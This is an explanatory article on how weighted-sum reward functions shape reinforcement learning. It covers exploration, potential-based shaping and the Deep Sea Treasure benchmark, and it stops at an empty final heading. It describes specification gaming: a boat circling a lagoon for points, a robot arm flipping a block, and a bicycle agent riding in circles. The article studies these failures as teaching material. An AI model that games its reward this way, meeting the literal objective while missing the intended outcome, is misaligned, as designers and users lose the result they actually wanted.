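# How scalarised reward functions shape exploration and specification gaming in reinforcement learning

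## How several goals become one reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a single number, but the people who choose it nearly always want several things at once, such as a car that is both quick and safe or an answer that is both correct and short. They combine these goals into one number using a rule, most often a weighted sum. Any such rule is called a scalarisation.

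The weights in that sum determine how much of one goal the agent will give up for another. They also influence which strategies the agent comes across during training. If the sum omits something important or weights it badly, an agent can score very well while doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

### The learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) reinforcement learning textbook, explains the basic loop with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a reward and a new state. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also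 go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities that depend on the state: with a low battery, say, recharge nine times in ten and search once. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

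G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction for students, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards: cash now is better than cash later, and an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not be finite.

The discount factor γ already determines how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto's chapter, five steps bring rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, and γ is 0.5. The return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. If γ were 1, the return would be 12. If γ were 0, only the first reward of −1 would count, and the agent would do better to stand still if that earned a reward of 0.

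### Weights as rates of exchange

The can robot's reward function sets a second exchange rate. Its designer wants cans and dislikes rescues, and the rewards of +1 per can and −3 per rescue make one rescue cancel out three cans. Ignoring discounting, a policy that collects four extra cans but needs one extra rescue therefore earns a higher total reward, even if the person who has to fetch the robot would not accept that trade.

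*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the general form. If the measured quantities are kept separate, each step yields a reward vector **r**, a list with one entry, or component, per aim. A weighted sum, written **w**·**r**, multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results, so each weight is the amount that one unit of its component adds to the total. The survey gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. The components are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are the day's prices per kilo, and the sum is an amount of money.

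Few aims come with a market price. Take a delivery robot, with invented numbers throughout. Its components are parcels delivered, items broken and energy used, the last two with a minus sign. Weights of 1, 2 and 0.5 mean that one breakage cancels two parcels, that one parcel pays for two kilowatt-hours, and that avoiding one breakage is worth up to four kilowatt-hours. Only the ratios matter for the ranking of policies, since doubling all three weights doubles every total. Suppose the robot has three possible policies, with these results per shift:

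| Policy | Parcels | Breakages | Energy (kWh) | Total at weights 1, 2, 0.5 | Total at weights 1, 3, 0.5 | Total at weights 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 4 | 16 | **14** | 10 | −10 |
| Slow | 20 | 1 | 10 | 13 | **12** | −2 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If the penalty for a breakage rises from 2 to 3, driving slowly yields more reward than driving fast. If the breakage penalty stays at 2 but the penalty for energy use rises to 2, the robot gets the most reward by staying in its dock.

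Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same in a simulated particle that had to travel along a line to a goal. One component was −1 for every step before arrival, the other a charge for fuel. With all the weight on time, the best policy is to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the other half. Shift some weight to fuel and the best policy coasts in the middle. With no weight on time at all, the best policy is not to move. (The trained agent did not quite manage this. It kept up a small constant push, burned some fuel and never arrived.)

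The table also shows why weights are awkward to tune. Raising the breakage penalty to 2.3 changes nothing, because fast driving still earns more reward, and the robot breaks four items per shift. At 2.4, slow driving earns more and the robot breaks one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power station operator who wants twice the output but cannot get it just by doubling the weight on output, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. The paper describes the usual workflow as semi-blind. Engineers guess weights, train an agent, then adjust the weights and retrain until its behaviour is acceptable, without learning how much better an untried set would have been. The paper cites two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both fast and smoothly. The earlier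 study got acceptable results with one scalar reward, but the later one tried several ways of combining the aims and found better policies.

Hayes and colleagues also argue that a government should set the weights for a reservoir, rather than leaving them to an engineer by default, because the weights determine how much preventing floods matters relative to irrigation. Even a designer who knows exactly which trade-offs are acceptable may struggle to express them as a reward. The paper *Tiered Reward* (2022) warns that this can be difficult or impossible without prior knowledge of the environment.

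### Why learning algorithms want a single number

Keeping the vector leaves some policies unranked against each other. Fast driving delivers more parcels than slow driving but breaks more things, and the results alone don't determine which is better. Roijers and colleagues call this a partial ordering. A policy with 30 parcels, 6 breakages and 18 kilowatt-hours can still be discarded, because it is worse than fast driving on two counts and better on none. The policies left after all such comparisons form the Pareto front, where improving on one aim means losing on another. All three policies in the table are on it.

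A typical learning algorithm also needs a relative weight for each goal to determine which way to adjust the policy. After a batch of attempts, it makes actions more likely if they were followed by a better return than expected. Suppose a short cut brought two extra parcels and one extra breakage. Counting only parcels would make the short cut more likely, and counting only breakages would make it less likely. If each parcel is worth 1, a penalty of 1.5 per breakage makes the short cut more likely, while a penalty of 2.5 makes it less likely.

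The weighted sum has a mathematical convenience besides. Because multiplication distributes over addition, pricing every step and adding up gives the same answer as adding up first and pricing the totals:

**w**·E[Σ γᵏ**r**ₖ₊₁] = E[Σ γᵏ(**w**·**r**ₖ₊₁)]

where E stands for the expected value. Standard algorithms, which assume that rewards add up over time, therefore work unchanged. Other rules can break this. Suppose the designer cares about the smaller of two totals, and one step yields (0, 3) and the next (3, 0). The totals are 3 and 3, so the smaller is 3, but the smaller entry at each single step is 0, and two zeros make 0.

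Researchers disagree about whether one number is enough in principle. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one received number. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) reject this as the general case in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Their opponents had argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent with a vector reward can optimise any measure of utility directly and can adapt when priorities change, which an agent that has only seen the sum cannot readily do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports proofs by other researchers that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a scalar. Vamplew also co-wrote the 2014 survey and the 2021 guide, so those two works and *Scalar reward is not enough* are closer to one school's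 case than to three independent assessments. That school works on multi-objective reinforcement learning, whose methods keep the vector and look for good compromises, though most practitioners still use the sum.

### Which policy is best, and which policies the agent tries

So far this section has covered only how the weights determine which policy has the highest return. The agent has to find that policy by exploring, that is, by trying actions whose results are uncertain. Most algorithms explore by leaving some randomness in the policy, which tends to shrink as some actions prove more rewarding than others. If the randomness shrinks too early, the agent settles on the best of the few things it has tried.

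The difficulty of the search depends partly on how often the agent receives a reward. In chess, the reward is sparse if the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the game. A walking robot has a dense reward if it is rewarded at every time step in proportion to its forward motion. When rewards are sparse, the agent has little information to guide it until it first succeeds, perhaps by luck.

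The delivery robot can show how a weight affects exploration without changing the best policy (the numbers are again invented). A second depot holds 50 parcels, each adding 1 to the reward, and lies behind ten junctions. Each junction has one right turning and one wrong one, and a wrong turning ends the trip. Every turning uses one unit of energy, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A robot that knows the route scores 50 − 1 = 49, and a robot that stays in its dock scores 0. But a robot that turns at random reaches the depot once in 1,024 trips, so its average trip gains about 0.05 from parcels and loses about 0.2 to energy. After a few hundred trips it has most likely had only negative rewards, and an algorithm that favours whatever has scored best so far will teach it to stay in its dock.

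If the weight on energy use is zero, the best policy stays the same, but random trips no longer reduce the total reward, so nothing discourages the robot from making them. If the weight is above 5, the best policy changes, because the energy penalty for even a perfect trip exceeds the reward for completing it. Weights between roughly 0.025 and 5 don't change the best policy, but they discourage the exploration needed to find it.

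Research on reward design also treats the two effects separately. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions share one optimal behaviour, but agents learn it faster from some than from others. In toy problems, agents learned faster from a penalty for every step than from a reward at the goal. Rewards for intermediate steps worked best when they grew as the goal came nearer, and dense rewards helped only when carefully designed. These rules may not carry over to large neural networks, because the problems were small and the algorithm kept its estimates in a table. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds that a flawed reward can keep an agent on locally optimal actions at the expense of the overall goal.

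A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, which designers add to speed up learning. It can change both what the agent tries and which behaviour earns the most reward. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. Such a reward would probably get the program to attack sooner, but it could also make a loss with many captures worth more than a win with few. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on language models, describes every added shaping component as one more thing for the policy to exploit.

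### Proxy rewards and specification gaming

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for the reward function that captures the designer's actual preferences, usually called the true reward, and r̂ for the approximation that the agent optimises, usually called the proxy reward. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug without breaking anything. The designer might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. This reward is a sum of several components, but it still only approximates what the designer wants, and anything left out of the sum effectively has a weight of zero.

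*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task specification; as a test of the learning algorithm, the result counts as a success. Such failures don't require ill will. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points to accounts in which the agent simply puts less effort into qualities that nobody measures.

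An agent that games its reward gets a high proxy return but a poor true return, whereas an agent that has failed to learn gets a poor proxy return too, at least compared with what was available. Watching their behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart. The delivery robot stays in its dock both in the table, where the energy penalty is 2, and when the penalty is 0.1 and the second depot is ten junctions away. In the first case, staying put is the best policy under the stated reward, so only different weights will get the robot moving. In the second, a return of 49 was available, so better exploration might be enough without changing the energy penalty.

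Bugs in a simulator are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because they take the specification to include the training environment, and the designers had assumed something false about its physics. It is still useful to separate such cases when studying weights, because a designer can fix the faulty physics that allows the sliding without changing the weights. The arm's trick with the Lego block would earn the same reward on a real table, so the reward has to change.

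## The bicycle and the boat: rewards for progress that paid for going in circles

When a goal is far away, an obvious shaping reward is a small bonus for every step that brings the agent closer. In 1998 two researchers gave such a bonus to an agent riding a simulated bicycle, and the agent rode in circles. A year later three others published a theorem about which shaping rewards avoid this problem.

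### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function did reward the circling.

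Suppose the agent started a kilometre from the goal, earned one point per metre of approach and lost none for retreating (the numbers are invented). Riding straight there would earn 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres would bring the bicycle about 100 metres closer during half of each lap and take it back during the other half, so each lap would earn about 100 points and end where it began. After ten laps the agent would have about as many points as the whole journey would earn, and it could keep circling. If d is the distance to the goal before a step and d′ the distance after it, the reward is max(0, d − d′), which gives approaching a weight of 1 and retreating a weight of 0.

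Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this form in a controlled experiment. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, seeing only a small area around itself, and find the single gap in a wall or line of lava. It got a reward of nearly 1 for reaching the goal quickly and nothing for failing. When it also got a bonus for every step closer to the goal, with no penalty for stepping away, none of 20 runs learned the task, whereas 19 of 20 comparable runs learned it without the bonus.

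The trained agents went in loops in almost every test. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, counting the turns. Repeating this forever earns a discounted bonus of about 2, on the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

### The boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, however, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used the game to measure how well its learning systems could race.

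The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was also higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally, so better exploration would not have stopped the circling.

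Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling. That explanation fits the bicycle well but the boat slightly less well, because a shaping reward is added to some other reward, and in OpenAI's description the points from targets are the score itself. If a designer removed the targets, the agent might have nothing left to learn from. The designer would need to add a reward for finishing before deciding how to shape it.

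OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or people could rate its races. It could also infer from many similar games that the goal is to finish the race. OpenAI pointed out a weakness in this last idea. An agent that had learned from many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is serious.

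### How large a prize would end the circling

Whether a prize for finishing stops the boat from circling depends on the size of the prize and the discount factor. In an invented race, circling earns 1 point every 10 steps for as long as the boat keeps going. Finishing takes 100 steps, earns a single prize R and ends the race. For simplicity, the boat hits no targets on the way to the finish.

With the formula for the return in the previous section, a reward on step n counts γⁿ⁻¹ times its face value. The two returns are therefore

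Circling: γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

Finishing: γ⁹⁹R

With γ = 0.99, circling is worth 0.914 / 0.0956 = 9.55 and finishing is worth 0.370R. Finishing wins only if R exceeds 9.55 / 0.370, or about 26. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

| γ | Return from circling forever | Return from finishing | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.57 | 0.006R | 252 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 0.370R | 26 |
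| 0.999 | 99.6 | 0.906R | 110 |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 0.990R | 1,010 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent more patient, but this favours the loop over the finish. The prize counts for about two and a half times as much, while the loop is worth ten times as much because it keeps giving reward after the race would have ended. At γ = 0.95, the agent discounts future rewards so heavily that a prize 100 steps away hardly counts. The prize needed to make this boat finish is lowest very close to γ = 0.99, where it is nearly 26, so a designer who offered 25 could not achieve this by adjusting γ.

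Without discounting or a time limit, no finite prize is large enough to make finishing better than circling forever. If the limit is 1,000 steps and the prize R is more than 10, the best plan is to circle for 900 steps, collecting 90 points, and use the last 100 to finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour this sort of delay. A milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate this way, although it can still change which route scores best.

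### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that leaves the best policy alone whatever its size. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

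F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Along a path of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

On a path of any length, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, every completed path receives a shaping total of −Φ₀, whichever route the agent took.

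A closed loop starts and ends in the same state, so without discounting its shaping rewards add up to zero. With discounting, one lap of L steps leaves a small remainder, (γᴸ − 1)Φ₀. Endless laps add up to −Φ₀, which is what every other path gets, so the loop gains no advantage.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a short road on which every move costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for each move in the right direction makes a forward move worth +2 and a backward move worth −1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a forward move is still worth +2, but a backward move is worth −4. Going forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

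The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. Its proof uses the Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state,

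Q(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. The values under any fixed policy also shift by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

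The proof assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The shaping reward must use the same discount factor, γ, as the task, and final states must have a potential of zero. If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach a final state. The potential must also stay fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential for training language models, notes that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes with the policy.

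Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any other shaping reward that depends on the transition, there may be a task in which it makes a worse policy look best, so a designer who knows nothing more about the task can rely only on this form. With more knowledge of the task, a designer may be able to use other forms safely. For example, a bonus that the agent can collect only once might be harmless on a particular course.

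### Applying the theorem to the boat

With a prize of 10 and γ of 0.99 in the invented race, circling is worth 9.55 and finishing 3.70, so the boat circles. The points for targets could be replaced with shaping rewards based on a potential that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 5 just before the finishing line. The boat would then gain a little for each stretch of the course it covers and lose it again if it turns back. Crossing the line ends the race and resets the potential to zero, so the last step earns roughly 5, the prize of 10 minus the lost potential of 5. Over the whole race the discounted shaping rewards cancel, leaving finishing worth 3.70 and circling worth 0, so any positive prize would be enough to make finishing the better choice.

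The designer could even keep the targets by setting the potential to the number of targets currently down. Hitting a target would then earn about a point, and its reappearance would take about a point away. The designer would still need to reward finishing, because without that reward every policy, including staying still, would have the same return.

The Lego arm from the previous section has a problem of this second kind. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block, and flipping the block over earned that reward without any repeated bonus. A potential-based reward might help the arm learn sooner, but flipping would still earn the height reward if that reward stayed the same. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with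 the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one such condition.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it must help by changing what the agent tries while learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains this exactly for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. The size of the correction depends on the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value for the next state.

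Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that never does, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s in its table. Say γ is 0.9, the agent moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, and the task itself gives no reward. If the first learner's table starts at zero, its error is the shaping reward, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The second learner receives no reward, but its old estimate is 2 and its new one is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so its error is also 0.7. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences.

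The two learners also choose actions alike. The second learner's entries are higher by Φ(s), but this amount is the same for every action in a state, and most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between entries. For example, one common rule takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise, so both learners would choose each action with the same probability.

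Potential-based shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are good. In the example, the step to a better state raises the estimate for that action, so the agent is more likely to repeat it even before it has reached the goal. Real rewards gradually correct the guess if it is wrong. Wiewiora concluded that, when the states fit in a table, designers could set the starting values directly and skip the shaping reward.

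But a bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic starting values and no randomness in the environment, it grows only polynomially. The delivery robot that stopped making trips and stayed in its dock had much the same difficulty, because its early trips made every route look worse than not moving.

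### How much faster agents learn

Ng and colleagues tested their idea on a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction at least 80 percent of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward still to come. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains in such grids as great, but adds that the method needs a well-chosen potential, which requires knowledge of the task.

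Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that good guidance can reduce how many states an agent has to explore. In one of their mazes, the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left. Without guidance, the agent has to search both sides, but with a rough estimate of each state's value it can soon ignore the right side. The benefit was much smaller in a maze with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Their algorithm used the estimates to scale an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions, and to cap its own predictions. The proof therefore supports guidance in general more than the formula of Ng and colleagues.

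*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards, but were much less sensitive to how large the researchers made them. That may be more useful to anyone setting weights by trial and error, since a poor choice does less damage.

To avoid designing a potential, Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's own current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant. This improved the median score across 40 Atari games, and a constant of about 2 gave the best overall results. The game-by-game comparison somewhat favours the method because it uses the best of six settings for each game. With γ = 0.99, the proof that learning converges covers positive constants only up to about 0.005, so the Atari results are experimental evidence and don't follow from the theorem.

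### When a harmless reward still gets in the way

A guarantee about the best policy does not limit how long an agent takes to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by directing exploration away from the useful states. Recent experiments show that even a good potential can fail because of details that make no difference to the theorem.

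Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learner the ideal potential, the true value of every state. On a 25×25 grid, it learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0. When they started at −1 or 1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. With Q-values that start at 1 and γ = 0.95, a step has to earn more than 0.05 to raise the estimate, so even a good move can look worse than an action the agent has not tried. If the Q-values start too low, any action the agent tries early looks good, and the agent tends to keep choosing it.

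To fix this, they added a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which shifts the reward for ordinary steps by a fixed amount. On the grid with a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting values. When each step gave a reward of -1 instead, the matching shift worked very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. The shift created a large reward for ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit, and some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

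Discounting can also penalise small steps forward. When potentials are positive, it reduces the shaping reward at every step, so that reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, an improvement of less than about 0.1 brings a penalty.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments show how much the choice of potential matters when there are obstacles. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the lava. With the wider of two fields of view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 for the shortest path, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 for the straight line. The shortest path's gain over no shaping was only just statistically significant with this view, but clearer with the narrower one. The straight line can point into the lava rather than through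 the gap, where the shortest path goes. Computing the shortest path required a full map, which the agent never saw.

The straight-line potential also led to more deaths in lava. It rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because falling in ended the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so avoiding the lava remains the best policy. Early in training, though, 53 percent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29 percent with the shortest-path potential and 23 percent without shaping.

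Some agents went back to looping. On the easier task with a wall and the narrower view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus a negative potential gives at every step, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause remains unknown. This failure differs from the bicycle's because reaching the goal was still the best policy under the discounted reward, and these agents did not learn it.

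Gupta and colleagues observe that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may change the best policy, as in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2. *Tev* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks, gives credit for partial progress because an agent that never completes a task would otherwise have nothing to learn from. It deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policies stay the same, but scores every attempt that passes the final check above every attempt that fails it. In the boat race, such a rule would rank even the slowest finisher above a boat that only circled the lagoon.

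## Deep Sea Treasure: solutions that a weighted sum cannot find

The bicycle and boat agents earned rewards for behaviour their designers did not want, but a weighted sum can also fail when every component measures something the designer wants. In the delivery robot's table, each of the three policies was the best at some set of weights. Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem, has ten policies that are reasonable compromises, but no set of weights makes eight of them the best.

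### The submarine and its treasures

The agent steers a submarine through a grid of ten columns and eleven rows, starting in the top left corner. It can move one cell up, down, left or right. Each column has one treasure on the sea floor, and the trip ends when the submarine reaches one. The reward vector has two components, which are −1 for every step and the value of the treasure on arrival.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues used the problem in a 2008 paper on the limits of scalarisation and included it in a set of benchmarks in 2011. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues criticise it as too simple in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021). Nothing in it is random, and the submarine can reach only 60 cells, so a table of about 240 Q-values covers every state and action. It is popular nonetheless: eight of the 14 publications that the same researchers tabulated in *A Survey on Discrete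 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022) had used it. The small size is an advantage for studying weights, because a reader can check the best policy by hand.

*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the original treasure values, which run from 1 to 124. The table below adds the length of the shortest route to each treasure and the undiscounted total reward, treasure − c × steps, for three values of the step penalty c.

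| Treasure | Steps | Total at c = 2 | Total at c = 6 | Total at c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | **−6** |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | −16 | −19 |
| 3 | 5 | −7 | −27 | −32 |
| 5 | 7 | −9 | −37 | −44 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 | −40 | −48 |
| 16 | 9 | −2 | −38 | −47 |
| 24 | 13 | −2 | −54 | −67 |
| 50 | 14 | 22 | −34 | −48 |
| 74 | 17 | 40 | −28 | −45 |
| 124 | 19 | **86** | **10** | −9 |

Every richer treasure takes longer to reach, so all ten are on the Pareto front. But with a penalty of c per time step, the highest total always comes from either the furthest treasure or the nearest one. Their totals are equal when 1 − c = 124 − 19c, which gives c = 123/18, or about 6.8. The submarine should go to the furthest treasure if c is below that value and the nearest if c is above it.

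The treasure worth 50 beats the nearest treasure only if its 49 extra points outweigh the penalty for 13 extra steps, so the penalty per step, c, has to be below 49/13, or about 3.8. It beats the furthest treasure only if saving five steps is worth losing 74 points, so c has to be above 74/5, or 14.8. No value of c meets both conditions, so a designer who thinks 50 points in 14 steps is a sensible result can't make it the best policy by changing the penalty.

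The step penalty also affects exploration. From the starting cell, the submarine can only move down to the nearest treasure, worth 1, or right into open water, so if it steers at random, it ends at least half of its trips at that treasure. When c is between about 4.6 and 6.8, the nearest treasure also gives a higher total than every other treasure except the furthest. At c = 6, the nearest treasure gives −5, and an agent that goes past it gets totals as low as −54 before it finds the one trip that gives 10. The agent could easily settle on the nearest treasure, as the delivery robot settled on its dock, although a much better policy exists.

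### The shape of the Pareto front

On a graph of treasure value against steps, the ten points rise slowly to 16 at step 9, then steeply to 124 at step 19. A straight line from the first point to the last passes above all the others. At 14 steps the line is at about 90, so the treasure there, which is worth 50, would have to be worth more than that to become the best choice at some weight.

When treasure is plotted against steps, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is the step penalty c. As this line slides upwards, the last point it touches has the highest total. If the points bulge upwards, changing the slope makes each of them the best in turn. Where the front sags, which researchers call concave, only the two ends of the sagging stretch can be best. Roijers and colleagues call the policies that are best at some set of weights the convex hull. A convex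 coverage set is a smaller selection of these that still includes a best policy for every set of weights. In Deep Sea Treasure, the convex coverage set has two members and the Pareto front has ten.

The same thing can happen in the mine from the first section. Roijers and colleagues imagine three sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields some of both. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, but its yields are so low that no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. No weighted sum can therefore represent the owner's preference.

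Results on Deep Sea Treasure are hard to compare because many researchers have changed the map. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a redesigned version in which each treasure is the best choice for about a tenth of all weights. The Farama Foundation's documentation for a common software version, *Deep Sea Treasure*, lists a convex map as the default. An algorithm based on weighted sums can find every treasure on a convex map but only two on the original.

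### Tossing a coin between two policies

The submarine can do better than some fixed choices by picking its treasure at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each trip and goes to the nearest treasure on heads and the furthest on tails. On average, it brings back treasure worth 62.5 and takes 10 steps. Always fetching the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps, so the coin toss is better on both counts.

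An agent that chooses between the two end points by flipping a biased coin can get an average result anywhere on the straight line between them. All eight middle treasures lie below this line, so for each of them, some coin gives more treasure on average for the same average number of steps. More generally, *SURF* (2026) states that the possible sets of frequencies with which an agent takes each action in each state form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Average rewards are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the set of averages that random policies can reach has no dents either.

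If only long-run averages matter, training with weighted sums finds both policies the designer needs to mix. The designer still has to choose the probability of using each policy, because the weights cannot determine it. At c = 123/18 every mixture has the same total, and at any other c one of the two pure policies is better than all mixtures.

Averages may be the wrong measure, because no single trip with the coin resembles the average one. The submarine either returns with a treasure worth 1 or stays out for 19 steps, and if it carries only enough air for 14 steps, it runs out on the longer trip. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that users often prefer a deployed agent without randomness, since unpredictable behaviour makes quality assurance harder.

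### Measuring the distance to a target

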